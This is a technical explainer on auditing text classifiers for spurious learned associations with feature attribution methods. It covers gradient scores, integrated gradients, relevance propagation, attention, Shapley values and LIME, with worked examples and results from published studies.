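# Feature attribution for auditing text classifiers for learned associations

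## Learned associations in text classifiers and the scores that reveal them

A text classifier assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a film review positive or negative, an online comment toxic or acceptable, or a pathology report by type of cancer. Most classifiers learn from documents that people have labelled, and part of what they learn is to associate a label with words that merely accompany it. Feature attribution methods score each part of a document, usually each word, by its contribution to the classifier's output. An auditor uses these scores to find which words a classifier depends on, then asks whether an expert would depend on the same ones.

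In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB film reviews, and it labelled 95.9% of the test reviews correctly. They then used a second model to search for the smallest edit to a review that would reverse the classifier's answer. One review praised the acting, characters and story of a wartime film and ended with "7/10". Changing only that score to "4/10" changed the classifier's answer from positive to negative.

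To check whether the review of the wartime film was a fluke, Ross and her co-authors took the 902 reviews in which an edit of at most 5% of the length had reversed the classifier's answer, and looked for tokens that the edits changed more often than their frequency would predict. When the edit made a review negative, the tokens it removed most disproportionately included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". When the edit made a review positive, "4/10" headed the list. The count shows that the wartime film was not an exception, but it covers only reviews that a small edit can flip, so it does not give the share of all reviews that the classifier decides by the rating. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) describe how sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB learn to largely ignore the rest of a review once it contains a phrase such as "3 out of 10".

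### From text to a probability

A neural classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token. Layers of arithmetic then combine the embeddings into one raw score per class, called a logit. With two classes, the classifier converts a logit z into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and 4 gives 0.98.

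Training adjusts the numbers in the embeddings and layers only to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Any word that helps predict the label lowers the error, so training gives it weight, whatever the reason for the link. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) point out in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* that the standard theory of statistical learning has no concept that distinguishes spurious links from sound ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) write in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that unconstrained systems often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels.

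Learned associations are easiest to see in a classifier with no hidden layers. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a logistic regression to sentences from film reviews. The model has one coefficient per word, and the logit is the sum of the coefficients of the words present. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" received large positive coefficients, but so did "animated" and "spielberg". The surname of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal had a more negative coefficient than the word "failure". For 366 words, the coefficient had a magnitude of at least 1.0, which is enough to multiply or divide the odds of a positive label by about 2.7. Annotators then judged 264 words and marked 90 as spurious.

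Ordinary testing does not expose these associations, because test reviews usually come from the same source as the training reviews and contain the same associations. Wang and Culotta separated test sentences in which a spurious word points to the right label from those in which it misleads, such as "Spielberg" in a scathing sentence about one of his films. Removing the spurious words made the classifier roughly 20% worse at ranking the first kind of sentence and up to 20% better at ranking the second. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could conclude that the words were worth keeping. Kaushik and his co-authors instead paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of test reviews with as few changes as possible. An older type of neural network scored 79.3% on the original reviews but 55.7% on the rewritten ones. The score of BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, fell much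 less.

### Correlation, use and justification

A learned association is a link between a text feature and a label that the classifier picked up from its training data and uses in its predictions. Bastings and colleagues define a shortcut as a learned decision rule that is not expected to hold if the data shift slightly. An auditor needs three facts to call a word a shortcut, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

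The word must correlate with a label in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give an example from MultiNLI, a large natural language inference dataset of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with the contradiction label, meaning that the odds of that label are 2.86 times as high in pairs with the word as in pairs without it. One can compute this ratio from the data before training a classifier.

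A classifier does not necessarily use a pattern that correlates strongly with a label in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten patterns that correlate with labels in MultiNLI, edited them out of the text, and checked whether the predictions changed. BERT depended on nine of the ten. RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design and the same training pairs, depended on six. Neither model depended on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern correlated strongly with a label (odds ratio 10.01).

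Finally, the classifier's use of a word must be unjustified. Under Wang and Culotta's test, the link between a word and a label is genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. "Wonderful" passes, but "Spielberg" fails because replacing it with another director's name doesn't change the sentence's sentiment. Their two annotators agreed on 96% of words, so the test is workable for short reviews and abusive comments. Kaushik and his co-authors derive a similar criterion from the theory of causation, in which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label.

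The film rating is harder to place in this scheme than it first seems. It is real evidence, because all else being equal, a change from 3 to 8 out of 10 does bear on whether a review is positive, and some of the crowd workers in the rewriting study made that change. The problem is that the classifier gives the rating too much weight. If it lets the rating override the rest of the review, it is liable to mislabel a review that quotes somebody else's score. Experts can disagree about where justified use ends, and an audit has to settle this with people who know the domain.

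### Negation words, identity words and later models

Research on shortcuts in text took shape around two cases, one of which was inference data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, which should have made the task impossible. The classifier was right on about 53% of MultiNLI and 67% of SNLI, an earlier collection built mostly on photo captions, where always giving the most common label scores 34%. It could do this because crowd workers had been given a sentence and asked to write one that followed from it, one that might be true and one that contradicted it. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. The best full model they tested got 86.5% of SNLI right overall but 72.7%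 of the pairs that the one-sentence classifier had missed, so it relied on these patterns only in part. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that every sentence in the data with the words "nobody is" carries the contradiction label.

The other case came from content moderation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, describe the unit's classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the classifier had too few harmless examples to learn the difference between an insult and a description.

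The problem persists in better pretrained models. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their search on a large set of online comments, six of the ten patterns they found contained identity words, and both BERT and RoBERTa relied on them. RoBERTa was the stronger of the two on inference, but its lowest accuracy on any identity group was slightly below BERT's.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, tested larger models by planting a shortcut. They inserted the word "honestly" into restaurant and business reviews, with a probability that rose from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews, and trained classifiers to predict the stars. They then reversed the pattern in a test set. BERT's macro F1 (an average score across classes, from 0 to 1) fell from 0.63 to 0.31. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters fell only from 0.51 to 0.47, but the 13-billion version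 fell from 0.72 to 0.16, so size alone did not protect models from the shortcut.

Models that are given a task as a written instruction, without training on labelled examples, bring associations from their earlier training. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They changed one gender word while keeping the clinical evidence the same. Gender had no diagnostic bearing on any of the diseases, but the model's answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and changed most often for hypertension.

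### What an attribution score is

In all these studies except the search for small edits, the researchers started with a suspect word or a way of generating suspect words. With feature attribution, the auditor instead starts with a document and a target output, such as the logit of the predicted class, and computes a score for every token. A positive score usually means that the token raised the output, and a negative score that it lowered it. In the experiment with "honestly", Zhou and his co-authors applied SHAP, which estimates a word's average effect on the output over many combinations of the other words. For BERT, the planted word's score towards the five-star class averaged 1.58, while the other tokens averaged close to zero.

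Scores for one decision on one document form a local explanation. A global explanation summarises what drives the classifier's decisions across many documents. Logistic regression provides both exactly and without extra computation. The coefficients of the words present explain the single decision, and the full list of coefficients explains the classifier. A neural network has no such list because the effect of a word like "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. Attribution methods therefore have to estimate the local scores, and a global explanation has to be built from those estimates.

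Different attribution methods can give different estimates of a token's importance. Bastings and colleagues applied four common methods to the same sentence and BERT classifier. One method ranked the token "eastwood" as the most important in the sentence, two ranked it as the least important, and the fourth ranked it near the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had tied actors' names to a sentiment could have found evidence for or against this suspicion, depending on the method.

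### Faithful and plausible explanations

How sensible the highlighted words look is a poor basis for choosing an attribution method, because a convincing explanation can misrepresent the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction. The judge would then trust the prediction for reasons the model didn't use.

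Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that testing whether users make better decisions with explanations does not measure faithfulness. They describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, even though its highlights would not reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that no method will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies what it explains, and that the useful measure is how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

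A scoring method that favours sensible-looking words will hide shortcuts the classifier has learned. The auditor's most important finding may be a high score on a word that looks absurd as a basis for the classification.

### Who audits, and in what order

Developers who audit before release are in the best position, as Jigsaw was, because they have the model, the training data and the labels, and can retrain. Ross and colleagues distinguish these developers from lay users, domain experts and other developers, who often have no access to the labelled data and must work from the classifier's predictions. An outside reviewer may only be able to submit text and read the output, which rules out any score that requires the model's internals.

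Hospitals worry that a model may pick up a decision staff have already made and return it as a forecast. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) addresses this problem in notes such as "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". Its method is to train a first model only as a probe, compute SHAP scores on the training notes, mask the suspect words and train again. A word counts as suspect only if it scores high and also appears on a list of discharge terms drawn up in advance, so a revealing word missing from the list will stay in. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) argues that, in addition to suppression, a clinical model needs evidence of what it used, computed for every document. A cancer registry that codes pathology reports by machine has the same need, and if its classifier can abstain and pass a report to a person,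 the registry will also want to know which words lead to abstention.

The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the target output and compute a score for each token in each document.
2. Test the scoring method on a classifier with a known, planted shortcut, since methods disagree.
3. Combine the local scores across the corpus into a list of terms for each class.
4. If the classifier can abstain, draw up the same list for its abstentions.
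5. Ask domain experts which of the listed terms they would rely on themselves.
6. Edit the doubtful terms in real documents to confirm that the output depends on them, and repair the classifier where it does.

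## Scoring words with gradients

The gradient of a classifier's output measures how fast that output would change with a small change to each number in the input. Training already uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, so the software for computing them is standard. The same software can compute gradients for the token embeddings, giving one number for every dimension of every embedding in the document in a single backward pass. The auditor still has to decide which output to explain, what to compare the text with, and how to reduce thousands of numbers to one per word. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method involves such choices, and that anyone who publishes a ranking of features should state them.

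### The target output

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that a gradient method explains a single number. For a classifier, that number is usually the predicted class's logit or probability, or the difference between two classes' logits.

With two classes, the choice between logit and probability usually does not change how the words in a document are ranked. If z is the logit and p the probability, the gradient of p equals the gradient of z multiplied by p(1 − p), which is the same for every token in the document. The choice does affect the size of the scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only about 0.02 at a logit of 4, so an auditor who adds up probability-based scores over many documents gives very little weight to the classifier's most confident decisions. With integrated gradients, the ranking can change too, because the method combines gradients from several points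 at which p differs. Bastings and colleagues tried both targets and found that the choice made a real difference only for integrated gradients.

With more than two classes, scoring words against a single logit can mislead. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a word that raises every logit by the same amount changes no probability, yet it gets a high score for every class. In a pathology report, "carcinoma" might behave like this. Subtracting the logit for lobular carcinoma from the logit for ductal carcinoma cancels whatever the word adds to both and leaves what favoured one diagnosis over the other. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses a target of this kind to study how language models predict a singular or a plural verb. If the classifier abstains, the auditor can explain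 either the abstention score or the class that came second.

### From a vector of gradients to one score per word

Write x_i for the embedding of token i, which has D dimensions, f for the target output, and g_i for the gradient of f with respect to x_i. The plain gradient method reduces the D numbers in g_i to a score s_i in one of three common ways:

- L1 norm: s_i = |g_i1| + … + |g_iD|
- L2 norm: s_i = √(g_i1² + … + g_iD²)
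- Mean: s_i = (g_i1 + … + g_iD) / D

For a two-dimensional gradient of (3, −4), the L1 norm is 7, the L2 norm is 5 and the mean is −0.5. Only the mean has a sign, and the sign is hard to interpret. If the mean is positive, adding the same small amount to every number in the embedding would raise f, but this does not correspond to any change of wording. The two norms measure how sensitive f is to the token but not in which direction, so a word that counts strongly for the predicted class can score the same as one that counts strongly against it. Despite this limitation, the norms can still help an auditor who only wants to find the words that matter. In the planted-shortcut tests of Bastings and colleagues, the L2 norm was the most useful score for BERT and the mean was among the worst.

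Many classifiers read pieces of words, so the scores of the pieces must be combined to score a word. A tokenizer might split "adenocarcinoma" into "adeno", "carcin" and "oma". Arras and colleagues note that the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm are additive, so the scores of the pieces sum to the score of the word. The ordinary L2 norm is not additive, since two pieces with norms of 3 and 4 have a joint norm of 5. Summing unsigned scores also favours words with many pieces, because each piece can only add to the total. In medical text those are often the technical terms, so a list that looks reassuring because technical terms top it may partly reflect the tokenizer. Taking the highest score among the pieces avoids this bias but gives up additivity.

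### Gradient times input, and where it fails

Gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

s_i = g_i · x_i = g_i1 x_i1 + … + g_iD x_iD

The score is signed, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a logistic regression whose inputs are 1 for words that are present and 0 for words that are absent, the approximation is exact, and the score of each word present is its coefficient. In a neural network, the gradient describes how the output changes only for inputs very close to the actual text, and the output may change quite differently as the input moves towards zero.

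A toy classifier shows how badly this can go wrong. Let x1 and x2 mark two cue words, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let the output be

f = min(1, x1 + x2)

Suppose a classifier's output is x1 + x2, capped at 1, where x1 and x2 are each 1 if a particular cue word is present and 0 if it is absent. In a document that contains both words, x1 + x2 is 2, so a small change to either input leaves the output at 1. The gradient is therefore 0 for both words, and so is gradient times input. A word that the classifier ignores would also score 0, so the scores don't distinguish the two words that matter from the rest. This problem is called saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) uses a similar example and presents DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input instead of relying on the gradient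 alone.

Saturation is likely in practice when a document repeats its evidence. A pathology report may give the diagnosis in the microscopic description and again in the summary. If one mention is enough for the classifier, its output may be as flat as in the toy example.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by starting from a baseline b, which stands for missing information, and moving in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the gradients met along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. In practice one takes m steps:

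s_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ g_i(b + (k/m)(x − b)), summed over k = 1, …, m

Here g_i(…) is the gradient computed at the point in brackets. The score is signed.

In the toy classifier with a baseline of zero, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each word is 1 during the first half of the path, where x1 + x2 is below 1, and 0 during the second half, where the output is flat. The average gradient is 0.5 and each input moves a distance of 1, so each word scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while an irrelevant word still scores 0.

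The two scores sum to 1, which is f(input) minus f(baseline). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, explains that this property, called completeness, holds for the method in general. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, so a score of 0.5 is half a unit of the change in output, while the plain gradient has no such unit. Completeness also helps check the arithmetic. With five steps, the toy scores are 0.4 each, and their total of 0.8 shows that the steps are too coarse. With 101 steps, the total is 0.99.

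The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose each cue word occurs in half of all documents and the auditor uses the average document as the baseline, so that x1 and x2 both start at 0.5. The output is already 1 at the baseline and stays at 1 all the way to the actual input, so both words score 0 again. Completeness still holds because the difference between f(input) and f(baseline) is also 0. An auditor should run the classifier on the baseline before trusting any scores. If a text of only mask tokens already gets a 90% probability of being positive, integrated gradients can account only for how the real words change that probability.

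For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests the zero vector as the baseline. Others use the average embedding, the padding token, the token for unknown words, or the mask token that models such as BERT learn to fill in during pretraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for the mask in a model trained throughout to predict masked tokens at every position. Such a model has processed masks in place of words many times and has learned to treat them as missing information. The argument is weaker for a BERT classifier, because fine-tuning on labelled documents normally involves no masks. However the model was trained, the points between a mask and a word are not embeddings of any token. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because the auditor must choose a baseline and a number of steps, usually with no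 known right answer to tune them against.

### Measuring embeddings from their average

Gradient times input implicitly uses the origin of the embedding space as its baseline, because it multiplies the gradient by x_i, and the position of the origin can be arbitrary. One could add the same vector c to every embedding and have the first layer subtract it. The classifier would give the same answers with the same gradients, but every token's score would change by g_i · c. Integrated gradients avoids this problem if the baseline also shifts by c, because it uses only the difference x_i − b_i, which stays the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as affine scale invariance.

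A team led from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States met the problem in a classifier for cancer pathology reports from the Louisiana and Kentucky registries. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, explain that the default coordinates of their embedding space were centred on the first word in the dictionary. Plain gradient times input would thus have compared every word in a report with whichever word happened to come first. They measured each embedding from the average embedding, x̄, instead:

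s_i = g_i · (x_i − x̄)

Measuring from the average embedding instead of the origin can reverse the sign of a score. In an invented one-dimensional example, the embeddings are 5 for "squamous", 3 for "specimen" and 1 for "small", the average is 3, and the gradient for the class squamous cell carcinoma is 0.2 at each word. Measured from the origin, the scores are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, so all three words seem to support the diagnosis. Measured from the average, they are 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so "specimen" no longer counts, and "small", which belongs to a competing diagnosis, counts against squamous cell carcinoma.

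The re-centred score equals integrated gradients with the average embedding as the baseline and a single step, taken at the actual input. It therefore removes the arbitrary origin but not the saturation problem. In the toy classifier, the gradient at the input is 0, so the score is 0 from any origin. The average embedding is also a convention and need not be the embedding of any real word. The team gained speed, since scoring took one or two seconds per report and LIME took minutes.

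Dhaubhadel and colleagues point out another limit of the dot product, which is that it keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the word's embedding. It drops the part at right angles, which would turn the embedding towards some unknown point in the space, and they see no simple way to interpret that part. The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient include it, which is one reason a word can have a large plain gradient and a small gradient times input.

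### Attention weights as explanations

Most current text classifiers are transformers, which compute attention weights that can look like scores for word importance. In each attention layer, the network updates a token's vector by mixing in vectors computed from other tokens, known as values. The attention weights are the mixing proportions, which are positive and sum to 1. A large weight on a word does not necessarily mean that the word had a large effect on the classifier's output.

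Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) summarise the dispute that followed in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights often correlate only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce similar predictions. If two sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be the only explanation of it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the value of attention as an explanation depends on how one defines "explanation" and how one tests it.

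A more practical objection for an audit, made in *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), is that attention is not specific to a class. The same weights are used to compute the logits for "toxic" and "acceptable", so they cannot show which class a word supported. They are also never negative, so they cannot show evidence against a class. Attention weights also leave out the values and the layers between attention steps. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through all the layers to trace information back to the input, but it has the same limitations.

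Achtibat and colleagues tested rollout on a film-review classifier built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They blanked out tokens from most to least important, then repeated the test in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A better ranking gives a larger area. Rollout scored −0.64, worse than a random ranking at −0.01. A version that weights the attention by the gradient of the chosen class scored 1.61. This suggests that rollout does poorly largely because it isn't tied to a particular class.

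### Relevance propagation

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and layer normalisation as the main reasons simple gradient scores are unreliable in transformers. Layer normalisation causes the same saturation as in the toy classifier, but in every layer. It rescales each token's vector to a standard spread, so doubling the vector beforehand leaves the result almost unchanged. Gradient times input, which estimates the effect of shrinking the vector to zero, therefore sums to nearly 0.

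Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the ordinary gradient at such points. It treats the target logit as a quantity of relevance and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. Each layer should hand on as much as it receives, a requirement known as conservation. Where a neuron j adds up weighted inputs, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed:

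R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

Here w_ij is the weight from input i to neuron j, z_j is the neuron's total, and R_j is the relevance that reached neuron j. Implementations add a tiny constant to z_j to avoid dividing by zero. A function with one input and one output passes all its relevance back to that input.

In the toy classifier, LRP passes the output of 1 back through the cap to the sum x1 + x2. Each word supplied half of the sum, so each receives a score of 0.5. LRP thus gives the same scores as integrated gradients here, using one backward pass and no path.

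But one can write the same classifier as f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). When both words are present, the max term is 0, so LRP assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 and both words score 0. The two versions give the same output for every input, yet LRP scores the words differently. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for both versions because it depends only on the function's gradients, not on how the function is written.

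In transformers, the trouble comes mainly from attention, where the network multiplies attention weights by values and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. It also treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, which stops relevance from vanishing at that step. AttnLRP handles normalisation the same way but splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, so it also traces what determined the attention weights. On the Llama 2 film-review classifier, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on the blanking test, compared with 1.72 with constant attention weights, 1.23 for integrated gradients and 0.12 for gradient times input.

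The equal split makes a factor's score depend on the order of multiplication. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 receives 12 and the other two factors receive 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 receives 12. Setting any one factor to zero would remove the full 24, so the difference has no basis in the function itself. They also built two small attention networks that computed identical outputs in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at only 0.79, while the scores from integrated gradients agreed perfectly.

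You et al. then compared scores on BERT sentiment classifiers with the effect of masking one token at a time. On short film-review sentences, the version with constant attention weights correlated with that effect at 0.52 and AttnLRP at 0.22. On full-length reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both. However, masking one token at a time can miss words that matter. In the toy classifier, removing either cue word alone leaves the output at 1, so the test assigns both words 0 and would penalise a method that gives each 0.5. AttnLRP did slightly better on a blanking test with the short sentences. The evidence does not settle which version an auditor should prefer, and running both takes little compute.

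Arras and colleagues make that easier by proving that both versions equal gradient times input with a modified gradient. The programmer marks certain quantities as constants for the backward pass, without changing the classifier's output. On BERT and Llama 3.2, AttnLRP ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast this way as with the existing toolbox. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software records during a forward pass, so a new architecture does not need its own implementation. *Revisiting LRP* finds that the earlier rules ignore the part of a transformer that encodes each token's position, so relevance is lost there and conservation fails.

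### Gradient scores on large language models

Much of the advice about gradient scores comes from studies of BERT, and there is reason to doubt that it applies to larger generative models. Arras and colleagues scored the words of real sentences in which a model had correctly chosen a singular or plural verb. The right choice depends on the verb's subject, so they checked how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. The table gives the percentages for one model of each family.

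| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (norm) | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

The plain gradient ties for first place on BERT but barely beats chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families. The task is not document classification, and a model may draw on words other than the subject. But choosing between two verb forms resembles a two-class decision, and the Llama 2 film-review results show the same pattern on generative models, where the gradient scores that need the least computation did poorly and relevance propagation did well. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses token scores to steer a model's behaviour, found integrated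 gradients more reliable on language models than either the plain gradient or a version averaged over noisy copies of the input. It did not test relevance propagation.

How these methods apply depends on how the developer turns the language model into a classifier. If the developer adds a classification layer and fine-tunes it, there is one logit per class and everything above applies directly. The developer can also ask the model for a label in words. If the answer is a single token, the target can be its logit or, better, the difference between the logits of two candidate labels. If the model writes several tokens before it reaches the label, the document influences the label partly through the model's own text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can accumulate over these steps, and proposes a score, Grad-ELLM,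 that combines gradients with attention at each step. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes another approach that carries importance back through each generated token in turn.

Choosing a baseline is also harder for models that write text from left to right, because most never train on a mask token and so have no learned stand-in for a missing word. Shilpika and colleagues use neither a gradient nor a fixed baseline. To score a token, they divide the probability of the model's response given the full prompt by the response's average probability when any token in the vocabulary may fill that position, then take the logarithm. The average weights each possible token by how likely the model considers it in that position. They have tried the method on eight models but only seven prompts, which is too few to show how it would perform across a corpus of documents.

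## Scoring words by removing them

An auditor can also score words by removing them from a document, running the classifier again and comparing the outputs. This works even when the auditor can only submit text and read the output score. It is slower than computing gradients because every altered text needs its own run, and a word's attribution score depends on which other words the auditor removes with it.

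### Leaving out one word

The simplest version removes one word, records the new output, puts the word back and moves on to the next. The score of word i is the drop in the output:

s_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Scoring every word in a 300-word document by removing it takes 301 runs of the classifier, one on the full text and one with each word removed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored words this way in sentiment classifiers for sentences from film reviews. They measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label when a word was removed, and averaged it over all the test sentences that contained the word. In the most accurate of their three networks, "masterpiece" had the highest score.

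Each score measured a word's support for the correct label rather than the predicted one, so a negative score marked a word that pushed the classifier towards a mistake. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative sentence that called a film flat but praised one performance. "Skip" scored −0.83 in a sentence that urged readers to skip work to see the film. Such scores are a quick way to find associations that cause errors, but they require labelled documents.

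Removing one word at a time misses redundant evidence. Suppose x1 and x2 are each 1 if a cue word is present and 0 if it is not. In the toy classifier f = min(1, x1 + x2), both words score 0 when both are present, although removing them together would bring the output down to 0. The method can also overstate the words' contributions. With f = x1 · x2, removing either word brings the output from 1 to 0, so each word scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. Li and colleagues also trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. That can catch redundant cues, but it doesn't give each word a score.

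### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 game theory paper on how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. For text, the calculation starts from an empty document, adds the words one by one in some order, and records how much the classifier's output changes with each word. A word's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

The toy classifier has only two orders. Whichever cue word arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each word therefore averages 0.5, and the two scores sum to the output. For a document of d words, the general formula is

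φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. Sarpong and Commey point out that leaving out one word computes only the term of this sum where all the other words are present. A redundant cue contributes nothing in that term.

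Redundancy still affects the ranking. If a pathology report names the diagnosis ten times and one mention is enough for the classifier, each mention gets a Shapley value of 0.1, so a less important word that occurs once could rank above all ten. Summing the scores over all occurrences of a word before ranking avoids this.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must account for the whole output, a missing feature must score 0, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. The proof takes as given v(S), the model's output when only the words in S are present, so someone has to decide what it means for a word to be absent. They can delete the missing words,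 mask them, or average the model's output over texts that contain the words in S. Each choice can give different Shapley values, and all of them meet the three conditions.

Exact calculation for a text of d words needs the classifier's output for all 2^d sets of words. A text of 20 words requires about a million runs, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for longer texts. In practice, people sample random orders for removing the words and average the results. The variance of this estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

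### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many words at once and works out afterwards how much each one mattered. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard procedure for text:

1. List the d distinct words in the document.
2. Draw a random number s between 1 and d, choose s of the words at random, and delete every copy of them.
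3. Run the classifier on what remains and record the probability y of the class to be explained.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, by default until there are 5,000 altered texts.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts y from which words are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

The fit chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_k π_k (y_k − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_kj)² + λ Σ_j β_j²

Here z_kj is 1 if word j is still present in altered text k and 0 if it is not. The last term discourages large coefficients, and at the default λ = 1 it matters little when there are far more texts than words. The weight π_k makes texts close to the original count for more:

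π_k = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

With the default width ν = 0.25, a text that has lost a tenth of its distinct words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02. Since s is equally likely to take any value up to d, the average altered text is missing about half of its distinct words. LIME therefore draws on texts quite far from the document, although its explanation is called local.

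Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width ν. In one of their examples, the score of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so whether the word counted for or against the class depended on a setting that few users change. More reassuringly, they proved that for a linear classifier, LIME's score for a word is approximately the classifier's coefficient for that word multiplied by the word's weight in the document.

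In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used it to find a shortcut in a classifier they had trained to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but for one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

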